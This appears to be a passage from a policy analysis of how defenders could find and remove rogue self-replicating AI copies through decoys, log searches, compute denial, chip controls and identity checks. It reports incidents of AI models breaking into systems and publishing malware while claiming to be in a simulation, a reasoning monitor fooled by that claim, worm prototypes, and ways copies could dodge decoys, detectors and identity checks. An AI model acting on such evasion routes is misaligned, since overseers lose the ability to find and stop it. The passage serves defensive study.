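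Decoys work much less well against an attacker that knows what to avoid. In *Perry*'s tests with scripted attackers, one arrangement of decoys delayed an ordinary attacker by 49% but delayed one that already knew the network's layout by only 2.5%. Agents that share information, as OpenAI's did on their message board, could warn each other about decoys. *Say Shibboleth* notes that researchers have already built attack agents that skip machines they suspect of being decoys. Knowing only that decoys are present is not much protection, though. In the largest study of human professionals, all 120 participants interacted with decoys, including those who knew about them.

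Decoys are better at revealing that a population exists than at listing its members. Suppose one in every 1,000 machines that copies attack is a decoy, and the copies choose targets at random and can't tell decoys from real machines. The chance that at least one of n attacks hits a decoy is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which reaches 95% at about 3,000 attacks. A population of 1,000 copies that each attacked three machines would very likely set off an alarm, but about 997 of the copies would not have touched a decoy. Defenders would have a few copies to study and would need another way to find the rest. Copies that pay for their machines and never break into anything might never encounter a decoy.

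### Anthropic's search of its own records

Anthropic's search for the break-ins by its own models shows how hard it can be to find rare events, even with complete records. In July, the company searched transcripts (records of what a model wrote and did) from about 141,000 runs of cybersecurity tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, Anthropic noticed another set of runs with internet access that the first search had missed. These included a fourth incident, from January 2026, which had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

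Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, about 3,400 times as many. A first pass flagged 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) that contained simple signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude then reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents, one for every 2.3 million flagged transcripts, and nothing else of similar severity.

The search initially missed the fourth incident because it did not cover the place where the incident happened, so a better detector applied to the same 141,000 transcripts would not have found it. Defenders looking for a rogue population would have far larger gaps in coverage, because the evidence would be spread among thousands of companies, many of which keep few or no records.

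Anthropic also tested whether its newer monitors would have caught the three incidents from July. Monitors that check and block actions as they happen caught this kind of behaviour reliably. Another type, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the most serious incident, in which Claude Mythos 5 published malware. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, so the monitor treated the harm as unreal. It is safer to base detection on an agent's actions than on its own account of them, which outsiders would rarely have anyway.

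### Why most flagged customers would be innocent

Rarity causes trouble for even a very accurate detector. Let p be the share of customers that are rogue copies, s the share of copies that the detector catches, and f the share of innocent customers that it flags by mistake. The share of flagged customers that really are copies is then

ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

Suppose 10 million customers rent machines from hosting firms to run AI models, and 1,000 of those customers are rogue copies, each with one account. The figures are invented, but rogue copies would surely be rare at first. If the detector catches 95% of the copies, it flags 950. The table shows how many innocent customers it also flags.

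| Innocent customers flagged by mistake | Number of innocent customers flagged | Copies flagged | Share of flagged customers that are copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99,990 | 950 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 9,999 | 950 | 8.7% |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 950 | 49% |

In the first row, the detector correctly clears 99% of innocent customers, yet more than 99 out of every 100 customers it flags are innocent. A firm that closed every flagged account would cut off almost 100,000 legitimate customers to remove 950 copies. Investigating each flagged account for half an hour instead would take about 25 person-years. The detector's error rate on innocent customers has to fall to one in 10,000 before a flagged customer is about as likely as not to be a copy.

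If a second test on the flagged customers is as accurate as the first and independent of it, it cuts the 99,990 innocent customers to about 1,000 and the 950 copies to about 900, so nearly half of those left are copies. Anthropic's two-stage search used this approach, though Anthropic could let Claude read 9.2 million transcripts without inconveniencing anybody. In practice the two tests would not be fully independent, because a customer with odd but legal habits may well look suspicious on both. Using tests from different observers, such as a hosting firm and a payment company, should reduce this overlap.

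By the same arithmetic, a clean-up gets harder as fewer copies remain. If the population in the example grew to 100,000 copies, about half the customers flagged in the first row would be copies. If defenders cut it to ten copies, the detector would still flag about 100,000 innocent customers, and investigators would have to check about 10,500 accounts for each copy they found. Defenders may therefore have the resources to suppress a population but not to find its last members, unless they have learned enough from the copies already caught to build a much more precise detector.

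The detector in the example also misses 50 of the 1,000 copies. If it misses them by chance, scanning again will catch most of them. If they run somewhere it doesn't cover, scanning again won't find them, and those 50 become the hard-to-reach group that keeps growing while the total falls.

### Hidden clusters

Copies running on their own hardware might be the hardest to reach. In *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024), Clymer and colleagues at METR considered rogue agents spread across many small clusters of processors. After consulting specialists, they concluded that if the agents competently used existing anonymity tools, the agents could probably hide most of the clusters, making it impractical for authorities to find and shut down all of them.

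METR's researchers disagreed about how seriously to take the threat, and METR did not make it a priority at the time. The argument assumes that the agents can get capable weights, earn money, acquire processors on a large scale and avoid serious mistakes while doing so. A sceptic can accept that well-hidden clusters would be hard to find and still doubt that agents would manage to build them.

Later research on a related problem mostly supports METR on concealment. Koopmanschap and Barten asked how governments could find undeclared AI processors under an international treaty. They conclude that detection is the first part of enforcement to fail as sites get smaller. Satellites reliably find sites above about 10 megawatts, mainly by their cooling equipment, but may miss smaller ones. A site of about one megawatt, with 1,000 H100s or the equivalent, has the same power signature as other buildings.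 If each copy needed one or two processors, such a site could run 500 to 1,000 copies.

Ownership records are better than satellite images but still have gaps. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research group Epoch AI, which located the sites of only 15% of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips, though it looked only for large sites. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them, and attributed 1.12 million to China and the remaining 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner. Their analysis leaves out gaming processors and other consumer hardware, which can also run small models, so the true gap is larger.

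Physical detection will probably get harder. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists power grid analysis among the ways to find large data centres. It cites an estimate that only about 500 sites worldwide exceed 10 megawatts, few enough to check individually. But it also reports that the work chips do per watt grows about 1.6-fold each year. At that rate, an equally capable cluster would need only a quarter of the power after three years.

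Human sources lose less of their value as sites shrink. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) argues that whistleblowers and records of who has held each chip could remain useful even if AI development were split among relatively small clusters. Agents that wanted a cluster of their own would need people to sell, deliver and install the equipment, and any of those people might talk. If they learned who their customer was, they would have less reason to keep quiet than the employees of a government programme. But small sites involve fewer people, and a contractor who installs a few racks of processors for an ordinary-looking company would have no reason to be suspicious.

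METR's argument is therefore convincing that a small hidden site is hard to find by searching, but weaker about a whole population. Copies at a hidden site still have to exchange data with the outside world and pay for electricity, so they leave traces with network operators and banks even if no satellite can find the building. Like any others, those traces are hard to pick out because they are rare. The best time to notice a hidden cluster may be before it starts running, when somebody has to buy the chips.

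## Denying compute

Every copy of a rogue AI needs a processor, and most of the world's powerful processors belong to companies that can choose their customers. Denying compute means refusing to sell or rent processors to the AI, or taking them back once it has them. In the growth model, refusing it new accounts lowers b, the rate at which copies multiply, and closing its existing accounts raises m, the rate at which defenders remove copies.

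### Who can cut off a customer

Most AI models run on processors called GPUs (graphics processing units). An AI processor may pass through several businesses between the factory and its user. Each business knows different things about the user and can refuse service in a different way.

| Business | What it can refuse or cut off | Evidence it has | Speed once it decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | New sales, and software updates for chips it has sold | The buyer's identity and stated purpose | Immediate before delivery, almost no power afterwards |
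| Data-centre owner | Power and network connections for a tenant's equipment | Contracts, power draw, complaints | Minutes, unless the contract requires notice |
| Cloud firm | An account and all the machines under it | Identity and payment details, traffic, complaints | Minutes |
| GPU rental marketplace, which matches customers with owners of spare processors | An account; the owner can also end the rental | Payment details and whatever it asks for at sign-up | Minutes |
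| Reseller, which buys capacity in bulk and sells it on | Its own customers' accounts | Much the same as a cloud firm | Minutes |
| API provider | An account or key | The full text of requests and replies | Seconds to minutes |

Businesses closer to the hardware can shut down more machines but know less about who is using them. A data-centre owner could stop one copy by disconnecting a cloud firm's equipment, but thousands of legitimate customers would lose service too. A cloud firm can stop a single machine, but if a reseller rented it out, only the reseller knows who the customer is. Most of the work would therefore fall to cloud firms, marketplaces and resellers, and their suppliers would mainly need to step in when one of them refused to act.

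The speeds in the table cover only the technical step, and deciding to act usually takes much longer. OpenAI needed five and a half hours after an alert to begin stopping agents on its own infrastructure, where it could read everything they wrote. A hosting firm would more often start with a complaint from a stranger.

### Cutting off an API

Agents that use a company's model through an API need almost no compute of their own. The essay *Personality self-replicators* points out that agents such as OpenClaw consist of small text files totaling about 50 kilobytes. The larger model in the Palisade tests was more than two million times that size. An agent this small could copy itself almost instantly and run on nearly any computer, so shutting down individual machines would be futile and defenders would have to stop it at the API.

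API companies already cut off customers routinely. Anthropic reviewed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, or two to three a day, according to a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). About two-thirds of the accounts had used AI to write malware. These bans are good evidence that the company can recognise misuse and act on it, but weaker evidence about how quickly it does so, because the number of bans doesn't show how long each account had been active.

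Governments can also order a much broader cut-off. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* recounts that the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to end all foreign nationals' access to its two newest leading models, citing national security concerns without defining them. The order did not concern rogue agents, but it shows that a government will cut off a very large group of customers when it considers the stakes high enough, and a similar order could cover everyone in an emergency.

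A population might continue after one company refused its requests, because the same text files can work with more than one model. It could switch to another company's model, or to an open-weight model that some firm offers through an API. Ending it would require every provider of a good enough model to act at about the same time, using a shared description of what to look for. Only a few companies provide the very best models, but many provide open-weight ones, so a cut-off by the leading companies alone might leave the population running but less capable.

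### What the law requires

The United States has come closest to regulating the rental of AI processors, but its rule is still a proposal nearly three years after the Commerce Department proposed it in January 2024. The rule would require American cloud firms, and foreign resellers of their services, to verify the identity of every foreign customer and report those who train large AI models with potential uses in cyberattacks. The department could then restrict or forbid accounts for particular foreigners or countries.

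Even if finalized, the rule would be poorly suited to stopping rogue AI. A customer who convinced the firm that they were American would face no further check. The reporting duty concerns training, which takes a great deal of compute, but a rogue copy only needs to run an already trained model.

US export controls restrict where companies can ship advanced chips, but mostly leave foreigners free to rent the same chips over the internet. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill the House of Representatives passed in January 2026, would let the Commerce Department control these rentals too. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require exported advanced chips to have a way of verifying their location. Either bill will have to start again if it has not become law when the new Congress begins in January 2027. Both target China's access to chips, so their main benefit against rogue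 AIs would be better records of who has the hardware.

The EU's AI Act regulates companies that develop, sell or use AI systems, but doesn't require firms that rent out processors to identify their customers. The NIS2 directive on cybersecurity does require cloud and data-centre companies to give the authorities an early warning of significant incidents within 24 hours. Under the Digital Services Act, a hosting firm can be liable for a customer's illegal activity if it knows about it and doesn't act quickly. That liability gives defenders some leverage over a host once they have identified a rogue copy, but doesn't help them find the copy.

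China has the strictest identity rules of the three. Its Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, requires companies to obtain users' real identities before providing network access and several other services, and Chinese cloud firms ask for identification before renting out a server. None of these American, European or Chinese measures requires a cloud firm to look for rogue AI among its customers or sets a deadline for cutting one off.

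### Controls built into chips

Some researchers and legislators want controls in the chips themselves, which would work even if the owner did not cooperate. The simplest is a location check. The chip contains a secret key, and a server at a known location sends it a random number. The chip signs the number with the key and sends it back. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply takes a time t, the distance d between the chip and the server can be at most

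d = ct/2

where c is the speed of light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond. A reply within 10 milliseconds means that the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of that speed, so the real limit is nearer 1,000 kilometres. Checks from several servers narrow the area further.

Technology for locating AI chips is fairly close to ready. By December 2025 Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, had built optional location software for its customers. But owners with something to hide can choose not to install it.

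Remote disabling is much further off. In one design, a chip needs a new digital licence every few weeks and slows down or stops without it, so the authorities could disable the chip by withholding the licence. Nvidia said in August 2025 that its chips have no kill switch and should not have one, because hackers and hostile governments could exploit it. A few days earlier, Chinese regulators had summoned the company over suspected backdoors in a chip it sold in China, so a chip with a kill switch would also be hard to sell there.

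Neither control would do much about copies on rented machines. A copy that rents a processor in a Virginia data centre would pass any location check, because the chip is where it should be. If the cloud firm knows about the copy, it can turn off the machine without a special switch. Chip-level controls would be more useful against hidden clusters, whose owners are unknown or unwilling to help, but controls that depend on a new chip design would not cover the great many chips that already exist.

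### How small a dangerous population would look

METR's 2024 threat model treated 10,000 H100-equivalents, the computing power of 10,000 H100 chips, as a dangerous scale for a rogue population. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and that about 16 million were in operation. A rogue population of that scale would have needed about 0.06% of the computing power in operation. The share is smaller now because companies have kept installing chips.

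Nobody would notice a rogue population using 10,000 processors from total chip counts, because Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner. Defenders would have to look at individual customers instead, and what they saw would depend on how the population had split itself up. A single customer who wanted 10,000 processors would have to negotiate a contract and would probably be asked who was paying, while 10,000 customers with one processor each would look like ordinary small businesses.

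The cost of renting machines might be a bigger obstacle than the shortage of chips. Air and colleagues put the price of a machine that can run a capable small model at $1–2 an hour, so 10,000 machines would cost $88–175 million a year. A population that rented this many would need to be far better at earning or stealing money than the agent in METR's money-making test.

Concentrated ownership of compute helps defenders up to a point. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025. If all five refused every rogue customer, the other 29% would still be about 5.8 million of the H100-equivalents sold, or 580 times METR's figure. Much of that isn't for rent, but a rogue population would need only a tiny part of it, just as a fast worm needed only the few paths that the simulated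 filters left open.

Denying compute should work better against a stolen leading model than against a small open-weight one. Some leading models may have more than 5 trillion parameters (the learned numbers in the weights), according to *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026). Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, a model of 5 trillion parameters would take up 2.5 terabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so one copy would need at least 32 H100s just to hold the weights. METR's 10,000 processors would run only about 310 copies, compared with 5,000 to 10,000 copies of a model that needs one or two processors. A customer who rents 32 linked processors is also easier to spot than one who rents a single processor.

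### A worm that runs on its victims' processors

A population that hijacks machines avoids all these businesses. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, by Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, describes the clearest demonstration, a prototype worm from the University of Toronto and its partners. The worm runs on an open-weight model small enough for one GPU. It installs the model on hijacked machines that have a suitable GPU. On weaker machines, such as office printers, it installs only the agent program, which sends its queries to a hijacked machine that has the model.

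The researchers released the worm in an isolated network of 33 machines, each with a common, real-world security weakness. They ran the experiment 15 times, for seven days each, without human help. On average the worm gained high-level access to 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4 of them, or 62% of the network. Some lines of copies reached a seventh generation. Growing from one copy to about 20 in a week implies an average doubling time of about 1.6 days, though many machines in a real network would not have such a weakness.

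Older worms carried a fixed set of attacks, so owners could stop them by fixing a few flaws. This one worked out an attack for each machine. It also used published security advisories to exploit three flaws that became public after its model's training ended. Guan and colleagues conclude that AI companies refusing service would not affect such a worm, and that removing any one machine would not halt it.

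The researchers are right about the AI companies, but defenders could exploit a weakness in the design. The weaker machines depend on those with GPUs, so cleaning one GPU machine could disable several copies at once, at least until those copies found another. The researchers also left out features for hiding the worm, so the test is a better guide to how such a worm could spread than to how hard it would be to find.

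Breaking into computers is a further obstacle for rogue AIs. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, argues in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* that the main technical bottleneck for worms that destroy data is developing new attacks at an expert level. Between 1998 and 2005, individual hackers regularly released worms that infected thousands to tens of millions of systems. Better security has since made this much harder, and states carried out the major attacks of recent years. The Toronto prototype's targets all had known kinds of weakness, so its success doesn't refute GovAI's argument. But many real machines also have such weaknesses because their owners are slow to install fixes, and GovAI expects many people to launch worms if AI makes it easier.

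### Anthropic's tests on television boxes

Many home computers have GPUs, but cheap internet-connected devices rarely have one powerful enough to run a capable model, so most of these devices could not run the Toronto worm's model. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, published by Anthropic on 12 October 2026, Zhou and Freeman study whether a population could manage with such devices alone. They conclude that small models may be months away from being able to replicate across devices such as smart ovens and unbranded Android television boxes. They expect such a population to double in days and to be hard to shut down because it would have no central point to switch off.

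The first of the study's three main parts tested whether a small model could get an AI model running on unfamiliar hardware, which is difficult even for many programmers. A model with 9 billion parameters succeeded on 8 of 9 types of hardware. Small models also did better when earlier copies left them notes. Nolan reports that their success rate rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones.

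The second part tested whether cheap devices could run a useful model. The researchers divided a model with 26 billion parameters among 15 television boxes that cost about $55 each, because no single box had enough memory for it. The model worked but produced only 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second. At that speed, a 1,000-token answer takes 43 minutes. If an agent had to write 100,000 tokens (an invented but reasonable figure) to take over its next set of boxes, it would need about three days, which is consistent with a doubling time of days.

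In the third part, an agent had to spread through eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices. GLM-5.2, a large model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the only open-weight model tested that completed every step. It reached all eight machines in four of five trials and seven in the other, according to 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site. Smaller models could do many of the steps separately but made mistakes when combining them.

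Zhou and Freeman acknowledge important simplifications, which The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) summarises. The imitation devices had an opening that required no login, so the success rate is an upper limit on the rate in practice. The devices were also too small to run GLM-5.2, which ran on a separate server. The agent was installing a smaller model than the one that powered it, much as Claude installed Qwen in the Palisade tests. The server would be an obvious chokepoint for a real population built this way.

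The warning therefore depends on a forecast that small models will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. Zhou and Freeman call this a rough estimate. Even if it is correct, a small model that can do the task on a fast computer would still have to do it at the slower speed of a television box.

### What the critics dispute

Ciaran Martin, who used to head Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called the study an interesting technical paper "with more than a hint of vendor exaggeration". Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026) reports his view that running a small model on cheap televisions doesn't amount to a security crisis. Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the operating system Rocky Linux, pointed out that the researchers' own software launched the agents, that the researchers told them to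 spread, and that the target machines were deliberately left open. He concluded that the experiment was "engineered to succeed" and still didn't demonstrate what its headline suggested.

Kurtzer's first two points are good reasons not to treat the study as evidence that models are inclined to spread, but they matter less for eradication, which depends little on why the copies spread. His third point is stronger, because breaking in is one of the hardest steps and the test skipped it. The Toronto worm broke into its targets and ran on their hardware, but it needed GPUs. No published experiment has yet shown a model that runs on cheap devices, breaks into more of them and installs itself there.

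Other experts were more worried. Zhengxiong Li, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Denver, told Reuters that a worm that could improvise ways into different devices might be hard to contain. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology thought the scenario was reasonable to consider after this year's incidents, but cautioned that nobody knows how likely it is. The study seems to make a population on household devices more plausible, but it does not show that one is imminent.

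A rogue population running on television boxes would also have little computing power. 华尔街见闻 reports the researchers' calculation for two million hijacked devices, roughly the peak size of a real botnet called Kimwolf. At 15 devices per copy, the botnet could run about 133,000 copies, with a combined output equal to that of about 40 H100s. This may be an overestimate, since the article gives a total of 80,000 tokens a second, while 133,000 copies producing 0.39 tokens a second each would produce only about 52,000. On the article's figures, matching METR's 10,000 H100s would take 500 million boxes.

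But weak copies can still be very hard to remove. If the population doubled every four days, it would grow from one copy to 133,000 in about 68 days. By the limited-pool formula, defenders would have to remove about 5,800 copies a day to be sure of eliminating the population whatever its size. Each copy needs all 15 of its boxes, so this could mean cleaning up to 87,000 boxes a day in people's homes if the remaining boxes could regroup. Needing every box would also make the copies fragile. If each box had an independent 2% chance of being offline at a given moment, a copy without spares would work only 74% of the time.

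### Which populations this could stop

Cutting off compute is most likely to work against agents that use an API. They depend on relatively few companies, which can read what the agents write and stop them within minutes. The companies would still have to coordinate, and act before the agents obtained model weights of their own.

Denying compute could greatly slow the growth of a rogue population on rented machines and remove every copy that a willing firm recognised. It could probably eliminate a population of stolen leading models, which need large and expensive groups of processors. Small open-weight models are harder to eliminate, because each copy needs only one ordinary rental and there are too many sellers for a few big firms to cut off supply.

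Cutting off rented compute can't remove copies from hijacked machines. Cutting off the copies' API access to stronger models as well might not weaken them much. When Anthropic researchers let a small model ask Claude Opus 4.8 for help, it made no difference because the small model did not know what to ask, 华尔街见闻 reports. The closest equivalent for hijacked devices is making them harder to break into. Britain has tried to do this by banning weak default passwords on new products, but the number of vulnerable devices falls slowly, as people replace their old ones.

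Defenders would still have a strong reason to protect data centres from such a population. Zhou and Freeman suggest that copies on cheap devices might eventually gain access to more powerful processors. On the figures above, breaking into one server room with 40 H100s would double the computing power of a population spread over two million homes.

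## Verified identity and account controls

A copy that rents its machine needs an account with a hosting firm and a way to pay. Opening the account takes an email address and usually a phone number. If the copy earns its own money, it also needs accounts on the sites where it sells its work. Any of these companies can ask who the customer is, and few would serve a rogue AI that answered truthfully.

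### What each check proves

Companies ask for more proof of identity when a customer using a false identity could cost them more. A social network may ask for only an email address and a phone number, while banks in most countries must by law verify their customers' identities.

| Check | Who commonly asks for it | What passing it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email address | Almost every service | The customer can read messages sent there | Who the customer is |
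| Code sent to a phone | Email providers, social networks, marketplaces, cloud and API companies | The customer can receive a text at that number | Whether the number is really theirs |
| Payment card | Cloud and API companies, online shops | The card works | Whether the customer is the rightful holder |
| Identity document | Banks, currency exchanges, some freelance sites, Chinese cloud firms | The customer has a document, or a picture of one, that looks genuine | Whether the customer is the person it names |
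| Live video or selfie | Banks, currency exchanges, some employers | A face that matches the document appeared on camera | Who will use the account afterwards |
| Personhood credential | A few platforms, mostly in trials | A real person obtained the credential | Who that person is, and whether they are the one using it |
| Registered agent identity | A few payment schemes, mostly in trials | Which person or company answers for the agent | How many unregistered agents are posing as people |

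A person can pass any of these checks and then hand the account to somebody else or to an AI. Remote checks are also getting weaker as AI gets better at imitating people. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) urged governments and standards bodies to reconsider how much they trust selfie checks with nothing else to back them up.

### Proof that a customer is a person

Their alternative is the personhood credential, a digital certificate that shows only that its holder is a real person. An issuer, such as a government, checks each person through a step in the physical world, such as an office visit, and gives them at most one credential. The holder can then use a cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof to show a website that they have a valid credential without revealing which one. Each website sees a different pseudonym for the holder, which stays the same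 whenever they return. The site can therefore limit each person to one account, and keep out people it has banned, without learning who they are.

The design relies on AI systems being unable to pass as a person in the physical world or break the best cryptography, as was the case when Adler and colleagues wrote. Issuers could switch to stronger cryptography if they had to, but they could do much less about a real person who obtains a credential and lets an AI use it.

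The best-known scheme is World ID, from World, a project that OpenAI's Sam Altman co-founded. A device called an Orb scans a person's irises to check that they are unique. Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) puts its reach in April at about 17.9 million people, or roughly one in 460 worldwide. Zoom plans to use it against impersonation on video calls, Docusign is testing it for signatures, and Tinder is extending a trial from Japan to the United States. Singal (2026), in *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents*, reports that World added tools for banks in October. The app is now available in more than 150 countries, but EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026) notes that people still need an Orb to prove they are human. None of these uses requires people to have a credential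 before they can rent a processor.

### Registered identities for agents

Many honest customers now let AI agents buy things for them, so some companies want to identify the agents too. "Know your agent" schemes extend know-your-customer (KYC) checks to software. Under the version in *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026), a firm would record who operates an agent, which person or company is ultimately responsible for it, what it may spend and how to revoke its authority. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) describes a protocol called KYAPay, which puts verified identity details and payment information into a single digital token so that an agent can sign up with a new service and pay in one step.

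Most of these controls are still proposals or draft standards. *Trust Without Trusting* (2026) cites work by the US standards agency NIST and a Singapore government framework for AI agents. The law is further behind, because current customer-check rules assume a human account holder. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the security of AI agents in commerce, notes that it is unclear who the "customer" is when an agent controls a payment account by itself.

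No one is accountable for a rogue copy, so it could register as an agent only under a false or borrowed name. But it would not need to register if it could pose as a human customer. Registering agents therefore adds little protection unless services can also tell that their other customers are people.

### How well the checks hold up

The best evidence that identity checks stop AI agents is that models struggled with them in AISI's RepliBench tests, but that evidence is more than a year old. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* shows a later rise in replication scores to over 60%, but this is an average over 11 of the 20 groups of tasks, with no separate score for identity checks. Models did best at obtaining compute and money, the stage at which most identity checks would occur, though the tasks were simplified. It would be unwise to assume that today's models still fail these checks.

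Phone checks are weak no matter how capable the models are, because people sell ready-made verifications in bulk. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* introduces an index that tracks these sellers' prices for more than 500 platforms. The table gives some average prices for the year to July 2025.

| Country or platform | Average price of one verification |
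|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 |
| Australia | $3.24 |
| United States | $0.26 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 |
| Russia | $0.08 |
| WhatsApp | $1.02 |
| Telegram | $0.89 |
| Amazon | $0.12 |
| X and Instagram | $0.10 |
| Shopify | $0.08 |

The sellers' lists also include cloud providers, OpenAI, online banks and currency exchanges, according to the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index's *Methodology*. A purchased phone verification may well be enough for a service that asks only for a phone number, but it would not satisfy a bank that also requires an identity document and a face check.

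Regulation seems to affect the price of a verification. One in Japan costs about 49 times as much as one in Britain, and the Cambridge researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules requiring photo identification. In April 2025 Britain became the first European country to pass a law against SIM farms, the banks of SIM cards that produce these verifications. But a platform that accepts numbers from anywhere gets little benefit from one country's strict rules. Platforms can also raise the price by recognising bad numbers. When the researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large seller and over 90% with another. At 21%, a buyer who pays for failures spends almost five times the listed price on each success.

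It is much harder to say how often false identities get past the stricter checks. In synthetic-identity fraud, a criminal combines real and invented details to create a person who does not exist. Often nobody notices and complains, so firms can count only the cases they discover, which makes any measured rate a minimum. Criminal prosecutions provide more concrete evidence.

North Korea has for years placed IT workers in American companies under false identities to earn money for its government. Oleksandr Didenko, a Ukrainian who received a five-year prison sentence in February 2026, ran a website where these workers could buy or rent stolen identities. He managed as many as 871 identities, according to the Justice Department's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in 'Laptop Farm' Scheme*. CyberScoop reports that he created more than 2,500 fraudulent accounts on freelance sites, money-transfer services,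 email services and social networks. A US federal agency also hired a North Korean worker, according to *US Government Hired a North Korean IT Worker, FBI Investigating* (Alger, 2026).

The workers have adapted as companies have tried to keep them out. According to the FBI, they now pay Americans to appear on camera, attend interviews, verify false identities and even submit fingerprints (Greig, 2026, *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms*). A live-video check can confirm that a real person is on camera, but not who will do the work afterwards. An AI that could not fake a face might likewise pay a person to appear on camera.

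The comparison is limited because these workers have a government behind them, while a rogue AI would have to find and manage its helpers alone. Human helpers are also a weakness. They can reveal the operation, they keep equipment in their homes, and one broker may supply hundreds of accounts, so brokers are chokepoints. US authorities seized Didenko's website in May 2024, and in September 2026 they targeted more than 40 homes in Texas and took 187 laptops and other devices. But Didenko's customers had been using the identities since 2021, and prosecutors allege that two men charged this autumn had been helping since 2019. Investigations that take years would be far too slow against a population that doubled in days.

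Personhood schemes have run into the same problem. Idena, a blockchain network launched in 2019, was designed to give each person exactly one account. Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman (2024), in *Compressed to 0*, found that it did verify humans, but that "puppeteers" controlled many of them and at best paid them to keep proving that they were unique. Ohlhaver and colleagues calculate that 23 entities controlled at least roughly 40% of the accounts by May 2022. World had similar trouble before its official launch. The Block's *Sam Altman’s Worldcoin rolls out fresh measures to combat black market* (2023) describes reports of credentials on sale for as little as $30. The company acknowledged the problem and announced countermeasures, so the price may be quite different now.

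### What a price per account does to a population

No identity check is perfect, so it is more useful to ask how much a check costs to get past than whether it can be done. *The economic security of Proof of Personhood services* proposes measuring personhood schemes by the price an attacker pays for each additional identity. The same measure works for any account.

Suppose a copy has s dollars a day left after renting its machine, a new account costs c dollars, and the hosting firm closes accounts after L days on average, which ends the copy. If the population spends all its spare money on accounts for new copies, each copy starts s/c new ones a day for L days, so

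R = sL/c

The population can grow only if a copy earns more with an account before the firm closes it than the account costs. The table assumes s is $10.

| Price of an account | R if accounts last 1 day | R if they last 7 days | R if they last 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | 20 | 140 | 600 |
| $30 | 0.33 | 2.3 | 10 |
| $100 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 3 |
| $300 | 0.03 | 0.23 | 1 |

In the top row, accounts are so cheap that something else would limit growth, such as the supply of machines. A firm relying on a 50-cent phone check would have to close each account within 72 minutes to bring R below 1. A firm that can't make its accounts more expensive can lower R just as much by closing them sooner.

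A higher account price also slows growth even when it is too low to stop it. The population grows by a fraction s/c − 1/L a day. If accounts last 30 days, it doubles every 10 days when an account costs $100 and every 42 days at $200. The higher price would give defenders about a month more per doubling to find the copies by other means.

The result depends heavily on s, and $10 a day is probably generous for now. The agent in METR's money-making test earned nothing. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) cites one that made about $200 in a week by publishing more than 2,000 blog posts. That is about $29 a day, while renting a machine for even a small model costs roughly $24–48 a day. But earnings could rise a lot. The Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* describes a group that used at least 80 stolen identities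 to bring in more than $5 million over several years, or about $62,000 per identity. Agents able to do and keep such jobs could afford almost any identity on the market, and price would matter even less to agents that stole money or identities.

Personhood credentials could impose a limit that money alone doesn't remove. If a service allows one account per person and never readmits anyone it has banned, each closed account has to be replaced using a different person's credential. Ten thousand copies with accounts lasting 30 days would need about 122,000 people a year at that service. All 871 of Didenko's identities would sustain only about 72 copies for a year. The limit is a serious obstacle for a population that has to recruit people one at a time, but less so where a market for credentials already exists, since 122,000 is under 1% of the people World has reached.

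### Copies that never sign up

These measures do little against copies on hijacked machines. Such copies add no new customers for a company to question, so c is effectively zero. The Toronto worm would have spread just as fast if every hosting firm had required a live video from new customers.

Accounts would matter to a rogue AI population only when it wanted something it could not steal, such as a way to sell its work. Strict identity checks might make things worse if they led agents to break into machines instead of renting them, since copies on hacked machines are harder to remove.

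### Privacy and people without documents

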